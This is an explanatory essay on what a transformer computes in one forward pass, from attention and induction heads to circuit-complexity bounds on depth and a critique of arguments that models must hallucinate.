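# What a Transformer's Forward Pass Computes, and How It Bears on What a Language Model Can Do

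## What a transformer computes in one forward pass

A language model takes text and computes a probability for each piece of text that might come next. Almost every large language model in use today is a transformer, a neural-network design from 2017. One run of the network, from input text to probabilities, is called a forward pass. It consists of a fixed, fairly short list of operations, mostly multiplications of vectors by matrices. The list contains no rules of grammar and no database of facts, yet models that produce all their text this way write working programs and sustain long arguments. Researchers disagree about whether the simplicity of the pass, or its limited number of steps, restricts what a trained model can do.

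### From text to vectors

Take the prompt "Marta Silva! Marta", as a crowd might chant it. Before the network runs, a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Assume that it produces four here: "Marta", "Silva", "!" and "Marta" again. (A real tokenizer might well split the names further.)

The first operation replaces each token with a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of the mathematics of these networks, write the vector for token $w_i$ at position $i$ as

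$$x_i^{(0)} = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i)$$

WE, the embedding, is a table with one vector for each entry in the vocabulary. PE supplies a vector for each position, so the two occurrences of "Marta" start with different numbers. From here on, the network works only on four vectors, one per position, and changes them step by step.

### Attention, worked by hand

Each layer of a transformer consists of an attention step followed by a small network, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). Attention is where information moves from one position to another. For every position the layer multiplies the current vector $x_i$ by three matrices and obtains a query, a key and a value:

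$$q_i = W^{Q}x_i,\qquad k_i = W^{K}x_i,\qquad v_i = W^{V}x_i$$

It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and averages the values with those weights:

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}},\qquad \alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}}},\qquad y_i = W^{O}\sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{i,j}\,v_j$$

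The dot product $q_i \cdot k_j$ is large when the query and key point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. The middle formula is the softmax function, which makes every weight positive and gives most of the total to the highest scores. A last matrix, $W^{O}$, converts the average back into a vector of $d$ numbers. The computation for position $i$ uses nothing from later positions, a restriction called future masking.

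Suppose queries, keys and values have only two entries each, and the final "Marta" has the query (4, 0). The table gives invented keys and values for the four positions, with the resulting scores and weights.

| Position | Token | Key | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marta | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | Silva | (1, 0) | 2.83 | 16.9 | 0.85 | (0, 1) |
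| 3 | ! | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | (0, 0) |
| 4 | Marta | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | (1, 0) |

For "Silva" the dot product is 4 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4, and 4 divided by √2 is 2.83. The other three scores are zero. The exponentials add up to 19.9, so "Silva" gets 16.9/19.9 of the weight, or 0.85, and each of the others gets 0.05. The weighted average of the values is

$$0.05\,(1,0) + 0.85\,(0,1) + 0.05\,(0,0) + 0.05\,(1,0) = (0.10,\ 0.85)$$

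If the first entry of a value stands for "Marta" and the second for "Silva", the last position has received a vector that mostly represents "Silva". A smaller query of (1, 0) would have given "Silva" a weight of only 0.40 and each other position 0.20. The size of the query therefore controls how sharply attention concentrates on one position, and training sets the entries of the matrix that produces the query.

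A real layer runs many of these calculations in parallel, each with its own matrices. Each calculation is called an attention head, and its vectors often have 64 or 128 entries. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes heads as moving information. In this account, the query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes and the form in which it delivers it. The two pairs of matrices are separable.

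### The residual stream, the MLP and the output

The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector already at the position. It overwrites nothing. The MLP then computes a further vector from the result, at each position separately, and the layer adds that too:

$$\mathrm{ff}(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, and the MLP could only stretch and rotate its input. ReLU lets each row of $W_1$ act as a detector. When the vector $x$ points far enough in that row's direction, the corresponding unit becomes positive and the matching column of $W_2$ goes into the sum. The MLP typically has four times as many units as the vector has entries.

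Because each layer only adds to the vector at a position, that vector is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can use different directions for different information. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative.

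A layer takes in one vector of $d$ numbers per position and returns one vector of $d$ numbers per position, so designers can stack layers. The whole pass through $L$ layers is the composition

$$\mathcal{L}^{(L)} \circ \cdots \circ \mathcal{L}^{(1)}(\mathrm{embed}(w))$$

in which each $\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)}$ performs the same operations with its own weights. Practical models also rescale the vectors before each step, a detail that Kolaitis and Sengupta leave out of their formulas, though they warn that it can change the theory considerably.

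After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the chant, the vector (0.10, 0.85) that the attention head delivered to the last "Marta" would raise the score of "Silva".

### What a second layer adds

The example did not explain where its keys come from. The key at "Silva" is strange because it matches a query from "Marta", although the token at that position is a different word. Building a transformer up from nothing helps show where such a key can come from. Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic did this, using models with at most two layers and no MLPs.

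With no layers, the network multiplies the current token's embedding by the output matrix, so it can represent only how often one token follows another, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". One layer of attention lets the current token and one earlier token jointly affect the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call these patterns skip-trigrams, and could read them off the weights like entries in a very large table. What an attended token contributes does not depend on which token attends to it, so a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this sort in trained one-layer models.

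A single layer has a related difficulty with the chant. The final "Marta" can match the earlier "Marta", but the useful token, "Silva", is one position later. The vector at "Silva" contains that token and its position but does not yet record that "Marta" came before it. The model can raise the probability of "Silva" because surnames tend to follow first names and this one appeared recently, but that is a much weaker clue than "Silva" having followed "Marta" earlier.

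Two layers can do better. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about that earlier token to the residual stream. The vector at "Silva" then encodes "preceded by Marta", and the vector at "!" encodes "preceded by Silva". In the second layer, another head computes its keys from this added information and its queries from the tokens themselves. The query at the final "Marta" therefore matches the key at "Silva", and the head copies "Silva" as its prediction. In the table, the key (1, 0) means "preceded by Marta" and (0, 1) means "preceded by Silva".

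Elhage and colleagues named the second head an induction head. They found it in a model trained only to predict text, then tested their account of it on a sequence of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times. The heads still attended to the right places. Statistics about which words usually follow which could not have produced this, since the tokens were random. They compare the two-layer models to a program that runs an algorithm, and the one-layer models to lookup tables.

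*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a later study of small models, supports this division of labour between the layers. It tracked training and found that the loss, the measure of prediction error, fell suddenly when the induction circuit formed, after which the model solved its task 99.99 percent of the time. Cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the model's output, while the second layer still received what those heads had computed, lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which shows that the first layer contributed almost entirely through the second.

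Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that on long texts a single layer must be far larger than a pair of layers to solve this task, whatever method it uses. The task is to output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. They measure the size of a network as the product of its number of heads $h$, the width $m$ of its vectors and the number of bits $p$ with which it stores each number. For a single layer to solve the task on every text of length $n$, $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $n$. Two layers can solve it with a constant number of heads and a constant width, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. Ignoring constant factors, for a text of a million tokens a single layer needs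 a size of at least about a million, while about twenty is enough for two layers.

The proof uses a communication problem. Alice holds $k$ secret bits. Bob holds a number between 1 and $k$ and wants to know the bit in that place, but only Alice may send a message. She does not know his number, so her message must be at least $k$ bits long to work in every case. Their inputs can be combined into one sequence by placing a symbol from Bob before each of Alice's bits. Bob uses a question mark for the bit he wants and a zero for each of the others, then adds another question mark at the end of the sequence. At the final question mark, a network that solves the induction task outputs the bit that followed the earlier question mark, which is the bit Bob wants.

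With a single layer, however, Alice can summarize. An attention head outputs a weighted average, and the part that comes from her tokens depends only on her bits, their positions and the final question mark, not on where Bob put his earlier question mark. So for each head she need only send a partial average of $m$ numbers and a partial total, at roughly $p$ bits per number, which makes her whole message about $hmp$ bits long. Bob cannot get his answer from a message much shorter than $k$ bits, so $hmp$ cannot be much smaller than $k$. The argument fails for two layers because, after the first, the vector at each of Alice's bits already reflects the symbol Bob placed in front of it, so she can no longer summarize in advance.

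The theorem describes how the required size grows with prompt length, and it does not rule out a very wide single layer. One head with vectors of 7,168 entries, the width of a large current model, and 16 bits per number gives a product of about 115,000. The bound therefore doesn't settle whether such a layer could handle prompts of ordinary length. Training may be a tighter constraint than size. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues in which one-layer transformers were hard to train on the task and two-layer ones were not.

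*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLP are enough for the basic induction head. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the result to induction heads that match on the last several tokens, for which an earlier construction had used three layers. Copying is not the only task that separates one layer from two, since *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, cites a similar lower bound for checking whether brackets balance.

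It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads, built from the same pairing with a head that attends to the previous token. But their detailed analysis covers only toy models and leaves out MLPs, which they acknowledge hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer.

### What designers fix and what training sets

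The induction head exists in the transformer's weights, the numbers that fill the matrices $W^{Q}$, $W^{K}$, $W_1$ and the rest, and not in its code. Designers choose the architecture before training, that is, the order of the operations, the number of layers, the number of heads and the width of the residual stream. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them so that the predicted probabilities fit the tokens that actually come next in a very large amount of text. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, so each forward pass applies the same weights to new text.

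The two parts differ greatly in size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the larger model, V4-Pro, has 61 layers, a residual stream of 7,168 entries and 1.6 trillion parameters, nearly all of them weights. A pass uses only 49 billion of these parameters for any one token because V4-Pro, like many recent models, is a mixture of experts. It replaces the single MLP in each layer with a large set of smaller ones, the experts, and sends each token through only six of them, besides any that serve every token. Each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which comes to roughly 98 billion operations per token. Attention's comparisons with earlier positions add to this total, and their number grows as the text gets longer.

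DeepSeek publishes code for running the model in a folder beside the weights. The file that defines the network is several hundred lines of Python, and the number of layers is a single entry in the network's list of settings. The file relies on a general library for matrix arithmetic and on separate low-level routines that speed up the calculation, so the full program is larger. A person could still read the network's definition in an afternoon, but the same code would produce gibberish if it were loaded with random weights.

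Most of a model's learned parameters are in its MLPs. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes two open models from OpenAI, reports that the larger one has 116.8 billion parameters, with 114.7 billion in the MLPs, just under 1 billion in attention and about 1.2 billion in the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. The MLPs' share is 98 percent, compared with two-thirds in a standard transformer, because the experts multiply the number of MLP weights without adding to attention.

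Current models also depart from the plain design in the formulas above. Many encode position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a vector at the start. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* describes several changes in open models of 2026, including layers that share keys and values and, in DeepSeek-V4, a compressed form of attention and an altered residual stream. These changes save memory or make training steadier, but none of them lets the network run more layers during a pass than it has.

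### From one token to a text

A forward pass produces probabilities for one next token. To write a sentence, the surrounding software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If it picks "Silva", the next pass starts from "Marta Silva! Marta Silva", and the same induction head can now find that "!" followed the first "Silva". The pass is deterministic, apart from small numerical effects. A chatbot's replies vary because the software usually draws at random among the likelier tokens.

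This loop can reuse earlier calculations instead of recomputing the vectors for the entire text at every step. Future masking lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so a new token at the end cannot change anything the network has already computed. The software therefore stores the keys and values of all earlier positions, for every layer, in the key-value cache. At each step, the network computes vectors only for the new token, layer by layer, and attention uses the cached keys and values for the earlier positions.

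The cache saves computation but takes up memory. vLLM, an open-source project that develops software for running language models, lists the cache's growth as one of two main difficulties with long inputs. DeepSeek uses compressed attention to shrink the cache. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, at a length of one million tokens the model needs 10 percent as much cache and 27 percent as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2.

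Masking also restricts how information moves through the network. On a grid with the text running from left to right and the layers stacked from bottom to top, each calculation draws on the layer below, at the same position or further left. Information therefore moves up the layers and rightward along the text, but never down. When the network computes something in layer 50 at the word "Silva", later positions can use the result from layer 51 upwards, through the cache, but no position can use it in layer 1.

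The output is the only route from the top layer back to the first. The software uses the vector at the top of one column to choose a token, which enters the first layer of the next column. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, build their analysis on this bottleneck, because a sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through text that a person could read. The route is also narrow, since a choice among some 129,000 tokens, about the size of DeepSeek's vocabulary, carries at most 17 bits, whereas the vector has thousands of entries.

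### Two meanings of "shallow"

People who call transformers shallow may have either of two things in mind. One is serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Adding up a thousand numbers takes 999 additions, but a machine that adds them in pairs, all pairs at the same time, finishes in ten rounds, so the serial depth is only ten. A forward pass has this character throughout. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with about 27 billion parameters, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the serial depth of a pass is at most

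$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

for a text of $T$ tokens, which makes 11,662 at the model's maximum length. Each doubling of the text adds only twenty steps. The same model performs more than 50 billion multiplications and additions for each token, at two per parameter. The figure of 11,662 is an upper bound, and it depends on what one counts as a single step. Even so, the contrast between thousands of steps in sequence and tens of billions in total shows the shape of the computation, which is very wide and not very deep.

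"Shallow" can also mean superficial, describing a model that produces text from regularities in wording without representing what the text is about. Serial depth does not determine whether a model is shallow in this sense. A network might need only a few layers to form a good internal model of how a bicycle's gears affect the effort of pedalling. A program that applies a spelling rule to a string ten thousand times, each time to the previous result, has great serial depth but handles only letters. Induction heads are another case where the two senses don't clearly match. They need two layers and carry out a general procedure that works even on tokens in random order, but a head that continues "Marta" with "Silva" need not represent a person.

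The dispute over forward passes involves two questions. The first is whether a fixed number of layers is too few for some tasks, which theorists study by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits of limited depth. It includes how far a model can get around any such limit by writing out intermediate text and reading it back (its chain of thought) or by running the same layers repeatedly in a loop. The second is whether the learned weights hold an organized model of the things that text describes, or only a very large stock of patterns in the wording. A model might do well on one count and badly on the other.

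## The view that a fixed number of layers limits what a model can do

The case for a depth limit starts from tasks in which each step depends on the one before. For example, someone might swap five cups in a row, two at a time, and ask where each cup is after 64 swaps. A person watching would update the arrangement 64 times. A transformer that must answer at once cannot do that if it has fewer than 64 layers and makes one update in each, so it needs a method with fewer sequential steps. Such a method exists for the cups, but the number of steps it takes still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same.

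### Sixty-four swaps in six rounds

Two swaps in a row have the same effect as a single rearrangement of the five places. If someone swaps places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3, the cup from place 1 ends up in place 3, the cup from 2 in place 1, and the cup from 3 in place 2. One can work this out without knowing which cups were there or what happened earlier. So 32 helpers, each given two consecutive swaps, could produce 32 rearrangements at the same time. Sixteen helpers could then combine those in pairs, and four more rounds would reduce the 16 results to a single rearrangement with the effect of all 64 swaps. The helpers perform 63 combinations in total, as many as one person combining the swaps in order, but they finish in six rounds instead of 63 steps.

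As with adding numbers in pairs, each doubling of the list costs one more round, so even a million swaps need only twenty.

Other questions about the same list are much easier. You can find out whether the number of swaps is odd or even by counting them in any order. But the final positions of the cups depend on the order of the swaps. Swapping places 2 and 3 first and then 1 and 2 sends the cup from place 1 to place 2, whereas the earlier order sent it to place 3. Counting the swaps therefore isn't enough to track the cups. A cleverer method might still track them in a constant number of rounds, however long the list is, and theorists use circuits to study whether one exists.

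### Circuits and their depth

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, without loops, that turns input bits into an output bit. Each gate computes a simple function of its inputs, such as AND or OR. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which corresponds to the running time on an ideal computer that can do any number of things in parallel. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with a circuit for each length $n$ and ask how size and depth grow with $n$.

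*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) gives the example of a circuit that checks whether a string of five bits contains two 1s in a row. Four AND gates each check one neighbouring pair, and an OR gate combines their outputs, so the circuit has a depth of two. A string of a thousand bits needs 999 AND gates, but the depth is still two.

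Three classes of problem matter for transformers. In all three, circuit size may grow at most polynomially in $n$.

| Class | Gates | Depth | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR and NOT, with any number of inputs | constant | Does the string contain 11? |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates | constant | Are more than half the bits 1? |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT, with at most two inputs | grows as $\log n$ | Where are five cups after $n$ swaps? |

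A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Tracking five shuffled cups is in NC1 because the cups have only 120 arrangements. Two rearrangements can be combined by looking up the result in a 120-by-120 table, which takes a fixed number of gates. Combining $n$ rearrangements in pairs takes a number of rounds that grows as $\log n$.

Each class contains the one above it in the table. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute majority. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that nobody even knows whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists expect these classes to differ.

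### Why a forward pass fits in TC0

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that TC0 circuits can reproduce any forward pass if the network's numbers have at most $c \log n$ bits, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text and $c$ is a constant. The proof goes through the network layer by layer and uses two facts about circuits.

Any function of only a few bits has a shallow circuit. A group of $c \log n$ bits has $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ possible settings, so a polynomial-size circuit can have a separate AND gate for each setting and an OR gate that collects the settings for which the answer is 1. This circuit is a lookup table, and its depth is three, counting the NOT gates, however complicated the function is. Circuits of this kind can compute the attention score between any two positions. They can also compute the entire MLP at one position, because the vector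 there has only on the order of $\log n$ bits.

Attention's weighted average draws on all $n$ positions, which involves far too many bits for a lookup table. The circuit instead uses majority gates, which can add up $n$ numbers of $\log n$ bits each in some constant depth that Merrill and Sabharwal write as $d_\oplus$.

A layer then costs a depth of 3 for the scores, $d_\oplus$ for their total, 3 for weighting the values, $d_\oplus$ for adding them up, and 3 for the MLP. With 3 more for the initial embedding, a network of $L$ layers has a circuit of depth

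$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,L$$

The formula does not include the length of the text. A longer text requires more gates in parallel, but not a longer chain of gates.

What a transformer can be proved to compute depends heavily on the assumed precision of its numbers. Earlier proofs that transformers can in principle run any program allowed numbers of unlimited precision, and a single such number can encode a whole text. Merrill and Sabharwal consider this unrealistic, since practical networks store numbers in 16 or 32 bits. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the number of bits stays fixed while the text grows without limit, the network is limited to AC0. It then cannot even spread its attention evenly over a long text. The assumption of $\log n$ bits lies between these two, and for a million tokens $\log_2 n$ is about 20.

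Making the network wider does not let it solve problems outside TC0 either. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) extends the result to networks whose width grows with the length of the text, as long as it grows no faster than a polynomial.

Theorists reached this result in stages. In 2019 Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* concluded that self-attention cannot in general emulate a finite-state automaton, a machine that reads its input from left to right and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The person watching the cups acts as such a machine, with 120 states. Hahn's proofs covered hard attention, in which each head puts all its weight on one position, and Hao and colleagues later placed these transformers in AC0. Real heads can also average over many positions. Merrill and colleagues showed that a transformer whose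 heads can average over tied positions can compute the majority, which is outside AC0, and they trained transformers that learned to do it. Their TC0 bound still assumed this form of attention, and the 2022 proof removed that restriction.

Hahn also compared transformers with recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries a state forward. Recurrent networks can emulate any finite-state automaton because they take more sequential steps on longer texts, but they are slower to train because they cannot process all positions at once. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that this tradeoff is general, and that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Training at very large scale depends on that parallelism. If they are right, larger models of the same kind will not escape the limit.

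TC0 includes nontrivial problems, such as multiplying two long numbers and sorting a list. Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that executes any TC0 circuit written in its prompt.

### What rests on an unproved claim

The bound limits transformers only if some interesting problem lies outside TC0, and it is a conjecture that tracking the cups does. A5 is the group of even rearrangements of five objects, the 60 out of 120 that an even number of swaps can produce. The word problem of A5 is to find the combined effect of carrying out a list of these rearrangements in order. Each rearrangement takes at most four swaps, so a network that could track the cups could also solve the word problem.

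In the 1980s David Barrington proved that this word problem is as hard as anything in NC1. His proof computes "$x$ and $y$" using two rearrangements of the cups, $g$ and $h$, in four steps: do $g$ if $x$ is true, do $h$ if $y$ is true, undo $g$ if $x$ is true, and undo $h$ if $y$ is true. If either condition is false, the cups return to where they started. If both are true, they end in a different arrangement, because the order of the moves matters. With five cups, $g$ and $h$ can be chosen so that the overall rearrangement is of the same type as $g$ and $h$ themselves. Each conditional move can then be replaced by another four-step sequence, level after level, until the moves reproduce an entire NC1 circuit. Each level makes the list of moves about four times as long, but the number of levels grows only as $\log n$, so the length stays polynomial in $n$. With four cups or fewer, the moves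 cancel completely after a few levels, even when all the conditions are true.

A constant-depth circuit that tracks the cups would therefore give constant-depth circuits for every problem in NC1. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through lists of every length. If they turn out to be equal, this conclusion no longer follows, but the theorem that a forward pass lies in TC0 still holds.

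Some other impossibility claims rest on the weaker assumption that TC0 differs from P. Under this assumption, according to Merrill and Sabharwal, a transformer cannot always determine whether a given grammar generates a given sentence, or whether a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is free of contradiction. Since P contains NC1, both claims could still hold even if TC0 were proved equal to NC1. Merrill and Sabharwal also suggest that if a transformer trained on an NC1 problem then solved much harder instances perfectly, this would be a small piece of evidence that the problem is in TC0.

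### Limits that need no conjecture

In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) studied function composition without using circuits. In function composition, the result of one lookup is the input to the next, as when finding someone's grandparent in a list of parents. They proved that a single transformer layer cannot do this when the number of people is large enough. The proof counts the bits that must pass between two parts of the input, as the argument about Alice and Bob did for induction heads. They also report examples of the failure with quite small lists. Their results on multi-step mathematical tasks that people regard as hard for language models again rely on complexity conjectures.

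Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, obtained the first bound that covers any constant number of layers and assumes nothing unproved. Their task is a longer chain of lookups. The text contains $L$ tables, ordered from the largest to the smallest, and ends with a short query made up of several parts. The lookups run the other way. The smallest table yields a number, that number together with one part of the query selects an entry in the next larger table, and so on up to the largest. A network with $L$ layers fails on some inputs whenever

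$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ the number of entries in each head's vectors and $p$ the number of bits per entry. One extra layer makes the task easy. A network with $L+1$ layers can solve it with a size that grows only as a power of $\log n$.

The proof depends on future masking. Every lookup after the first needs a part of the query, and the query comes last, so the vectors at the tables' positions cannot contain any information about it. In an encoder, a transformer without the mask, every position can read the query. The tables can then be combined in pairs, like the swaps, and about $\log L$ layers are enough. The mask limits decoders, the type of transformer behind today's chatbots, and Chen and colleagues used that limit to prove a bound that had seemed out of reach. A comparable result for encoders would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity.

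For practical sizes, the formula excludes almost nothing. With two layers the exponent is $2^{-8}$, or 1/256, so for a text of a million tokens the theorem rules out only networks for which $Hdp$ is at most about 1.06. To rule out every two-layer network with a size up to 1,000, the text would need $10^{768}$ tokens. Chen and colleagues were the first to prove without relying on a conjecture that depth matters in principle, but their bound does not predict where a real model will fail.

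### How long an input a few dozen layers can handle

The same difficulty affects the circuit results, and it is the main objection to this line of argument. A theorem about TC0 concerns inputs that grow without bound, but real prompts have a maximum length. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledged in 2022 that a transformer might solve these problems easily when $n$ is small, and their theorem does not establish how small $n$ must be.

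In *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) compared a transformer with a network of computers that exchange messages in rounds, each with too little memory to hold the whole input. They proved that the transformer and the network can simulate each other, with the number of layers roughly proportional to the number of rounds. Many of the methods that computer scientists have designed to need few rounds can therefore be carried out by transformers with few layers.

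To test the idea, Sanford and colleagues extended the induction task to several hops. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the most recent "a" before the final one is followed by "b", so one hop leads to that "b". The previous "b" is followed by "c", so a second hop leads to "c". Following $k$ hops need not take $k$ steps, because once every position has recorded where one hop leads, it can look up the record at that destination to get two hops, then repeat the process to get four, then eight. They proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough, so six layers can follow 16 hops. They also showed that the depth must grow in proportion to $\log k$ if the network stays small. This lower bound depends on a different conjecture, that small computers exchanging messages need on the order of $\log N$ rounds to tell one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of half the size.

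For the cups, Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a transformer with

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers can emulate any given finite-state automaton on inputs of up to $n$ symbols. The construction combines neighbouring stretches of the input in pairs, and each doubling of the length costs four layers. The 64 swaps therefore need 29 layers. By this formula 32 layers, a common number for small models, also reach 64 symbols but no further. The 61 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would reach 16,384 symbols, and 80 layers would reach 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 symbols for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, which is more than the formula supports.)

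Given these lengths, a model with 61 layers could in principle track the cups through more swaps than anyone is likely to type, in one pass and without writing anything down. The theorem about TC0 is still true, but this task would reach the limit it describes only with a very long sequence of swaps.

Merrill and Sabharwal obtained even larger numbers for graph connectivity, the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. For every pair of points, their transformer checks whether a path of length one connects them, then a path of length up to two, four, eight and so on. With 32 layers it handles 128 points, and with 80 layers about two billion. But the input for $n$ points must include $n^3$ blank tokens as working space, which is 2.1 million tokens for 128 points. Some heads must also operate without future masking, so an ordinary language model cannot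 use this construction.

Not every task can be shortened like this. Evaluating an arbitrary circuit, where each gate needs the results of the gates before it, is among the hardest problems in P, and most theorists believe that no parallel method solves those problems quickly. Merrill and Sabharwal note that if this belief is correct, even a transformer whose depth grows as $\log n$ cannot solve them. A model that worked through such a circuit one level per layer would run out of layers after a few dozen levels. The depth argument therefore still applies to problems like this at realistic lengths, and it limits them more severely than it limits the standard example of the cups.

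### Whether training would find these solutions

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show that training will reach them, though at small scales it sometimes does. Sanford and colleagues trained networks with two to six layers on the task with several hops, using sequences of 100 tokens. Networks with four layers could solve the task with up to 4 hops, five layers with up to 8, and six layers with up to 16, as the formula predicts. The trained networks' attention patterns also resembled the intermediate steps of the hand-built solution.

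Merrill and Sabharwal did something similar for A5. They trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and recorded the greatest length at which each still answered with at least 95 percent accuracy. The depth $d$ and the length $n$ followed the line

$$d = 4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$$

so doubling the length cost about five layers, close to the four of the theory. By this fit 64 symbols need only 13 layers, fewer than half of what the construction uses, and 24 layers reach about 310. Extra width hardly helped. In networks with six layers, every doubling of the width added about seven symbols. Reaching 310 symbols that way would take vectors with several hundred trillion entries.

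The networks in these experiments were trained under more favorable conditions than a language model. Each practised a single task, and the A5 networks received the correct running answer at every position of every sequence, so they could learn short stretches first and build on them. Merrill and Sabharwal report the best of several training runs for each depth. A language model encounters problems like the cups only occasionally, and its layers must also handle every other kind of text. The theorem about automata also provides a different set of weights for each automaton, whereas a chatbot given a puzzle is expected to follow rules that first appear in the prompt. According to Sanford and colleagues, developing a theory of how transformers learn such parallel solutions remains an open question.

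A model's failure at 30 swaps reflects its training rather than a limit set by its layers, because weights exist that would let a model with the same layers succeed. More or different training might fix the failure.

### From one pass to an agent

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue from the amount of arithmetic in a pass instead of its depth, and they reach a much broader conclusion that also covers agents, systems in which a language model decides on actions and carries them out with little supervision. They estimate that a language model performs about $N^2 \cdot d$ operations for $N$ tokens and vectors of $d$ entries, whatever the text is about. In a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, they counted 109,243,372,873 operations for every prompt of 17 tokens, whether it asked about renewable energy or for the solution of an equation. They reason that if a task needs more operations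 than the model performs, the model can get it right only by accident.

Sikka and Sikka support this with the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. Under this theorem, computers given sufficiently more time can solve problems they cannot solve with less. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a model, or an agent that uses one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" when a prompt contains a task whose computation time grows as $n^3$ or faster. They add that a second agent cannot reliably check the first agent's work, since checking may take as long as the task or longer.

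The central idea is sound for a single pass, because no method can finish a computation in fewer steps than it requires. The numbers fit less well. With 17 tokens and this model's vectors of 3,072 entries, $N^2 \cdot d$ is under a million, while the measured figure is 109 billion. That figure matches two operations per token for each of the model's roughly 3.2 billion weights. At ordinary lengths, almost all the arithmetic comes from applying these weights, which $N^2 \cdot d$ leaves out.

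Their examples have problems too. Multiplying two matrices of size $n$ by $n$ takes about $n^3$ steps by the usual method, but a prompt that spells out both matrices has at least $2n^2$ tokens. Then $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$, so by Sikka and Sikka's own measure the model has more than enough operations. They also consider checking whether a route through 20 cities is the shortest, and count roughly $10^{17}$ routes to compare. A method published by Held and Karp in 1962 finds the shortest route in around 400 million steps, which is less than the arithmetic in one 17-token prompt. These counts don't show that a pass can multiply the matrices or find the route, because the number of operations isn't the only limit. The cups need only 63 table lookups, but it is doubtful whether a pass can do them in order, since most of its operations must happen at the same time.

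The argument is weakest when it moves to agents. A model that lists all strings of a given length performs a new pass for every token it prints, so its total computation grows with the list. Sikka and Sikka compare the computation needed for the whole list with the computation used for one token. An agent may run thousands of passes, and it can use an ordinary program to do a calculation. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers allowed to write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve every problem in P, including all those that take $n^3$ steps. Checking a solution is also often easier than finding one. For example, filling in a large sudoku takes much longer than confirming that a finished one obeys the rules.

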